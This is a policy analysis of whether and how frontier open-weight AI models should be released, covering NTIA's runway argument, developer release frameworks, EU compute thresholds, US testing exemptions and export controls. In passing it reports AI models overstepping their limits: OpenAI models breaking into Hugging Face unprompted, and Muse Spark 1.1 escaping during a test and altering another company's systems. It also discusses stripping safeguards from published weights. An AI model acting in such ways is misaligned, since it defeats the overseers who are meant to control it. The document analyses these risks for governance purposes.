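Özcan and colleagues consider the possibility that some models will become too capable to release openly in any safe form, leaving most of the world without access to them. They accept that withholding these models may be the safest course, but the United Nations panel lists the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries among the risks. It also observes that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. Restrictions without an end date would prolong that dependence.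 One remedy is a restriction that lapses after a year or two unless its supporters produce new evidence, though a dangerous model could then become available because nobody acted in time.

### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face between acting before they have good evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma is more severe for open weights than for most technology because nobody can withdraw a published model the way a regulator can withdraw a drug when patients report side effects. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models.

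When the panel's report came out, the United Nations (2026) said that governments were making consequential decisions about AI "under great uncertainty". At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The science is here," and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). The panel's own summary is more cautious and describes methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped. Governments can act now and still heed that caution if they start by paying for better evaluation, which is useful whether or not they later restrict anything.

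Evidence about a model can take longer to produce than open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Active Site trial began in late June 2025, and its results came out in 2026, at least six months later. If open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones, they had caught up with the tested models before the results were published. A laboratory trial like this can inform general policy, but it is too slow to inform the decision on a single release unless the developer waits for the results.

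Many people take comfort from the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. That is right for rare disasters but too strong as a general rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the available models are dangerous, and a year passes without serious harm. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely harm would have been if the models were dangerous:

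P(dangerous | quiet year) = 0.2 × (1 − s) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8]

Here s is the chance that dangerous models would have caused visible harm within the year, and the formula assumes that safe models cause none. For large-scale fraud, s might be 90%, and a year without incidents would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%. For an engineered epidemic, s might be 10%, and the estimate would fall only to about 18%. A lack of incidents is therefore fairly good evidence about common crimes, but almost no evidence about the rare events that most worry supporters of restriction.

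Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. For misuse, however, they recommend acting early and setting lower capability thresholds for open models. The difference may be reasonable, since misuse of open models is much better documented. But evidence in this field arrives late, so if people wait for it before adding a risk, the models that carry that risk may already be public.

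NTIA offers a partial way out of the dilemma. It calls the lag between closed and open-weight models the "policymaking runway". During that time, the government can test the closed model and decide what to do before open-weight models have the same ability and it can't be withdrawn. That lag is now short. AISI estimates it at four to seven months for hacking, while NTIA's own study took nine months from the president's order to the finished report, five of them after the request for comments. A government that starts deliberating when the closed model appears will probably finish too late, so it has to decide in advance which findings would lead to which actions.

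An appendix to the report shows how to do this for weapons. The two questions are how much training a person needs to make a given weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and where they can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each combination of answers has a list of possible responses. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If the same person could get the materials only from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If an average person could make the weapon, even with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the listed response is to restrict the model.

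The agency presents the grid as an illustration and leaves the real thresholds to specialists. The grid is useful because it sets out beforehand what would change the government's position. The first question is its weakness, because nobody can ethically test whether a person with a master's degree can make a weapon. Specialists would have to judge this from benchmarks, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks, and study results so far have differed depending on which of these the researchers used.

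### What became of the US monitoring plan

NTIA advised leaving weights unrestricted. It also recommended that the government keep a list of specific risks with a warning sign and a threshold for each, measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, hire experts, and act when the evidence crossed a threshold. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

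President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the report appeared. Agencies could still have done the monitoring under other authority, and they did some of it. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. The institute's successor, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with other open and closed models, which is close to what NTIA asked for, and later helped to test Kimi K3.

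There is less public evidence of the rest of the programme. There appears to be no public list of risks with thresholds, and no regular US government measurement of the runway. The main public estimates of the lag come from AISI, Epoch AI, Mozilla and individual researchers. CAISI publishes models' scores on hacking tests, but no published rule specifies what score should prompt the government to act. Agencies may keep such thresholds secret, as they do with some other security matters. As far as the public record shows, though, the United States followed the advice to leave weights unrestricted but did not complete the monitoring that was supposed to make that advice safe.

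### Which claims later evidence could test

NTIA made two statements about capability that were precise enough to check. The first was that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from public information on the internet. This was a reasonable reading of the studies available in mid-2024, two of which had found no significant benefit from language models, but it is no longer a safe description of current models. AISI has since found that AI helps non-experts write feasible instructions for recovering a virus, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The Active Site trial still gives the 2024 statement some support for laboratory work, but the mid-2025 models it tested are already old.

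The second statement, in a footnote, was that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, which NTIA gave as a reason for not examining loss of control in depth. By July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a long simulated attack on a company network, though not reliably. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Those models were closed, so the incident provides little evidence about the added risk of open weights. But NTIA's reason for not examining loss of control in depth held for about two years at most.

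Other statements were too vague to be proven wrong. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of closed ones "within months or years". The measured lags of roughly two to seven months fit this, but a five-year lag would have fit too, and it would have called for a very different policy. NTIA also wrote that fraudulent emails and similar deception "may be" the most significant near-term cyber risk. The criminal chatbots that Cato Networks found in 2025 are consistent with that, but because of the word "may", the opposite finding would have been too.

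Seger and colleagues' main prediction has the same problem. They expected dangerous models in the "near future" and wrote of a "critical threshold" of capability, but their summary gives no date or measurement for either. Three years later, a supporter could cite Mythos 5 as confirmation, and a critic could reply that no open-weight model has yet caused a disaster. Their more specific claim, that no existing method could reliably stop people from removing a published model's safeguards, has held up better. Filtering has made removal harder in tests on small models, but nobody has shown that it works reliably for a model near the frontier.

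*Beyond the Binary* repeats a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task, and that the gap would shrink quickly. This forecast is easy to check because it includes numbers, and most estimates from 2026 are shorter, although they use different tests. The report's comparison of two individual models is less reliable. In 2025, it called Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company had flagged as a possible weapons risk, functionally similar to a DeepSeek model that anyone could download and that scored higher on an index of general ability. But a general index can't show that DeepSeek's model had the biological skills that worried Anthropic, and the report acknowledges that the index and Anthropic's undisclosed tests do not measure quite the same thing.

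The forecasters who predicted the result of the Active Site trial were wrong, but their approach was more useful. They gave numerical estimates of how many people in each group would finish the core tasks, and both were too high. Readers can see the size and direction of the error and use it to decide how much to trust the forecasters next time. NTIA could have done the same by giving, for instance, a probability that an open-weight model would match the best closed model of July 2024 on a named hacking test within a year.

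## How developers and lawmakers decide what may be released

Some developers and governments have written down what they need to know before a release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai that deals specifically with open-weight models near the frontier. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab have their own rules, and the European Union, the United States and China each treat published weights differently.

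### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people will use the model and who, if anyone, will oversee them.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, from a criminal to a faulty integration with other software.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a harm possible, especially at steps where people would otherwise fail.
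- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb. The developer then places the model in a zone:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that others have modified | Publish the weights |
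| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and the hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting companies and defenders have to limit the damage.

Resilience is an unusual criterion because it describes society rather than the model. A hacking model that would be too dangerous today might be acceptable in two years if companies patched their software faster. But published weights reach every country at once, and Tse and colleagues refer only to "the receiving society". Hardly any capable model could pass a limit based on the least prepared country, while a limit based on the developer's own country would leave people elsewhere bearing a risk that nobody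 assessed for them.

### How much lower the threshold should be

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer rely on filters, account checks and bans to reduce the risk, so it has to judge the most that a well-resourced group could do with the model.

They don't put a figure on the difference, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let H be the harm to expect if every attacker could use the model freely, L the most harm that is acceptable, and q the share of attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards. If people can easily remove an open model's safeguards, then

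closed model: q × H ≤ L

open-weight model: H ≤ L

The highest acceptable H for an open-weight model is therefore q times the highest for a closed one. The open limit is a tenth of the closed limit if closed safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, and half of it if they stop five in ten. These limits are amounts of harm, and nobody knows how to convert them into benchmark scores.

The argument depends on premise 2, that safeguards do not survive modification, and on closed models' safeguards working better. If filtering training data protects large models well, a much lower threshold for open models would hold back models that are safe to publish. If jailbreaks defeat closed models' safeguards nearly as often as modification defeats those of open models, the two thresholds should be close, and the one for closed models may be too high.

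Another part of the framework is more lenient. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing, including a third-party audit, for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. Models level with the frontier need standardised tests, and models well below it need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones, so few if any would have needed the audit. But if the best closed model is already dangerous without its safeguards, an open-weight model some way behind it could be dangerous too. Tse and colleagues do call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release, but the developer can run those tests itself.

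Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. Their involvement makes it more likely that the rules are practical and that at least one developer will follow them. However, the rules let the developer choose its own model's zone, and they require an outside audit only for models stronger than any Z.ai has published. Nothing suggests that Z.ai skewed the framework in its favour. But a developer that wants to publish will tend to read an unclear result as green, and outsiders will have little basis for objecting because the framework contains no numbers.

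### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-chosen release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for the closed Mythos 5 (news.baeke.info, 2026).

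Vetted security partners tried the model first, and broader access through Z.ai's service followed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after the two weeks, under a licence with few restrictions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Wagner had commented on the framework before its publication, so his remark is not an outside assessment of it.

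Under the framework, GLM-5.3 was in the yellow zone when Z.ai announced it. Only the green zone allows immediate full publication. The yellow zone allows a staged release, but Tse and colleagues don't say what conditions must be met before the last stage. Publishing the weights makes the deployment environment harder to oversee and increases the number of people who could misuse the model. Unless Z.ai also reduced the model's capabilities, resilience was the main thing that could have improved in two weeks.

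Z.ai's list of flaws found with GLM-5.3 suggests that two weeks was too short for much improvement. The list covered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, which had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. While the weights were still unreleased, Z.ai had made only 53 of the flaws public and was keeping the rest secret, presumably so that maintainers could repair them first. In Anthropic's similar project, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws after several months. Many of the flaws Z.ai found were therefore probably still unpatched when the weights came out, and anyone with the model could use it to search for them.

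Z.ai also announced the length of the delay, two weeks, before it had finished testing. It could have extended the delay after a bad result, but it didn't say what result would have made it do so. That makes the delay look more like advance notice to defenders than a test the model could fail. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for that rule.

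In October, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build the working attacks on unpatched Firefox browsers. The attacks show what the staged release had to prepare people for. They don't prove Z.ai was wrong to publish the model, since stronger closed models existed and defenders could use GLM-5.3 too. Staging a release only postpones the harm unless defenders do enough with the extra time to make premise 6 false.

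### Meta's and Thinking Machines' rules

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, covers both closed and open releases. Thinking Machines set out its approach in a much shorter post on 31 July. The two companies ask for different evidence.

| | Meta | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that permits publication | Catastrophic risk is "moderate or lower", even if adversaries retrain the model | The model adds no material risk beyond existing open-weight models |
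| Main comparison | What people could do without general-purpose AI | Open-weight models already available |
| Who decides | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | The company |
| Outside checks | Experts "where appropriate", and a published report | Four organisations chosen by the company |

Meta tests each model before adding safeguards and rates its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. A model is high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe such as the spread of biological weapons. Under the first version of the rule, from February 2025, Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. It can now proceed with either after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But a model is now more easily rated high or critical, because the first version required that it would "uniquely enable"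 a catastrophe.

The hacking rule has the clearest numbers. Meta first gives a model simple capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, the risk is moderate or lower. For a single challenge, a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts requires a success rate per attempt of only

1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 13%

so a model can fail most of its attempts and still go on to harder tests. It then counts as high-risk if, for example, it breaks all the way through a realistic company network in one of ten attempts without setting off an alarm. Kimi K3 completed the UK institute's simulated network once in ten runs, so its rating under a rule like Meta's might have depended on the alarms.

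The permission to proceed "with mitigations" allows less when a model's weights are published. Meta gives the example of a biology test on which a model should give safe answers at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under attack. Someone who downloads the weights and removes the refusals could bring both figures close to zero. Meta says that for open releases it will assume adversaries can retrain the model, and that it will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate its maximum capability. If Meta applies this strictly, it can't rely on refusals to justify publishing the weights of a high-risk model.

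In July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk in both biology and hacking without safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). It released the model as a closed service with several layers of protection. In August, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). On 15 October, it published an open-weight Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). It is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

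Meta's rule calls for an updated risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. To justify open release, the report would have to show that the open version is less capable than 1.1 in these areas, that further tests ruled out high risk, or that its safeguards survive retraining. The report could not rely on the filters around the closed service.

Thinking Machines aims to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It describes stages that start with monitored access for a few users and possibly end with published weights. One intermediate stage is a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor their use and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, but the technical argument for it is sound.

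Thinking Machines had Scale AI test its Inkling models for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as sabotage. This gives outsiders a larger role than Meta promises them. But Thinking Machines chose the testers and summarised their findings itself, and Willison said Inkling's documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

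Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), about two weeks before it explained its approach in a post. The post therefore justifies a decision the company had already made. It also leaves open what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, and how to measure whether defenders are ready, though the company has promised a more detailed framework.

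Meta's rule can work only if its testers can tell whether premise 3 is true, meaning that the weights have dangerous capabilities or someone can add them. If an outside group with better data can get more from the model than Meta's testers did, Meta will have published a high-risk model with a moderate rating. Thinking Machines instead relies on premise 5 being false for its models. If the open-weight models it used for comparison were already too dangerous, a model no worse than them could be too dangerous as well, and a series of small increases in risk could all pass.

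Meta's comparison with a world without general-purpose AI avoids that accumulation, because the baseline doesn't rise with each release. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the control group to use existing AI models. As those models improve, the control group will do better and the measured uplift of each new model will shrink, even if the total risk is growing.

### The European Union's computing threshold

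The EU's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the European market to document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model released under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties. A model probably isn't exempt if its licence requires large users to sign a separate commercial agreement, as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

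The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", a threshold that Constantin (2026) describes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* as exactly where frontier models start. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't forbid publishing such a model's weights, but the developer must assess and reduce the risk, which is difficult if the main safeguards disappear on release.

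The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line. A common estimate of the training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The six consists of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. According to Willison, Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives

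6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

By this estimate, Inkling is just over the threshold, but it would have been just under if it had been trained on 40 trillion tokens. That difference is unlikely to determine whether a model is dangerous.

A computing threshold is useful because a developer can calculate it before training ends, without testing the model. But it uses a shortcut for premise 3 by assuming that more computing means more dangerous capability. That assumption can fail badly. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the threshold, while the far more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold, and the rules won't cover them unless the Commission designates them individually.

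Someone who modifies a model can take over the developer's duties. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a simpler test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Inkling, that would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens, the amount in the largest attack on the Deep Ignorance models, would take about

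6 × 41 billion × 305 million ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁹

or one fifty-thousandth of that limit. Removing refusals can take far less. The computing test therefore exempts hospitals and small companies that adapt a model for ordinary purposes, but also people who strip out its safeguards. A regulator could still argue that stripping them significantly changed the systemic risk. Tse and colleagues accept that it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm.

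### The US exemption for open-weight models

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government testing before release. The White House finalised the details on 3 August but did not publish the document or the measures it would use, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

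Most public information about the programme comes from unnamed sources. The programme applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). On 4 August, officials told companies that open-weight models, including those from China, were exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In September, the White House still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

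Despite the exemption, the government can still test open-weight models after release, because anyone can download them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way. But such tests come too late to affect the decision to publish. Open-weight models therefore get less government review before release than closed models, even though the developer can't withdraw them afterward.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that any reason the government has for overseeing closed models also applies to open ones. He points to Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in letting Meta skip the same testing for the next version because it planned to publish the weights. However, Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might not be advanced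 enough to fall under the government's programme anyway, which weakens the example.

The White House has not published its reasons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved, but that objection applies to mandatory rules, and this programme is voluntary. A better defence is NTIA's runway argument, that tests of the leading closed models give early warning of what open ones will be able to do. This defence works only if premise 5 is false for most open releases, that is, if closed models already offer the same help. If an open-weight model led in a dangerous ability, or if safeguards on closed models kept most people from using that ability, the government would not test the risk until after anyone could download the model. A programme aimed at hacking might also miss a model unusually good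 at virology.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, proposes a deal that would instead encourage companies to release their models. Developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Evaluators would face pressure to pass models, since a failure would break the schedule that the government had bargained for.

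### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order was crude, but it took effect because one company controlled the servers that held the weights.

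No such order could work on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, because their developers are outside the United States and can't switch off the copies. US export rules also generally don't cover technology and software that are already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints", places where somebody still controls access to something people need.

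Before publication, the government could require an American company to get a licence to post its weights, although the company could challenge this as a restriction on speech. For models already published, MacCarthy points to sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have to obey US law. A ban could make them remove a dangerous model or refuse to run it. He compares this with gun control, which can reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. Tony Peng, a journalist he quotes, objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, because bad actors abroad would still download the model.

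Both are partly right, because removing a model from the main sites deters casual users more than determined ones. MacCarthy accepts that activity outside US jurisdiction is the real enforcement problem and proposes working with China on it.

Chip controls make it harder to train the next model or to serve many customers, but they do little to stop a person from running a model that is already public. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H200 processors. CNA reports that the open-weight Muse Spark runs on two Apple desktop computers. Companies may also evade the controls. The White House has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times.

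Controls on American weights make sense only if foreign developers can't soon publish an equally dangerous model, an assumption that is part of premise 5. If they can, the controls delay the danger by a few months at most, and customers who lose access to an American model may switch permanently to a foreign one.

### China's safety framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules for open models, tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify which uses are prohibited. Tse and colleagues call the framework version 2.0 in one place, but they cite the September document.

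These are recommendations, and in Tse and colleagues' account they set no level of capability above which a developer should keep the weights closed. They rely on other people for some of the control that the developer gives up, so they assume that premise 1 is only partly true. That is reasonable for businesses and for large models that most people use through a hosting company. But people who want to cause harm can ignore a list of prohibited uses, just as they can ignore a licence. For them, the decision that matters is still whether to publish the weights, which the recommendations leave to companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot.
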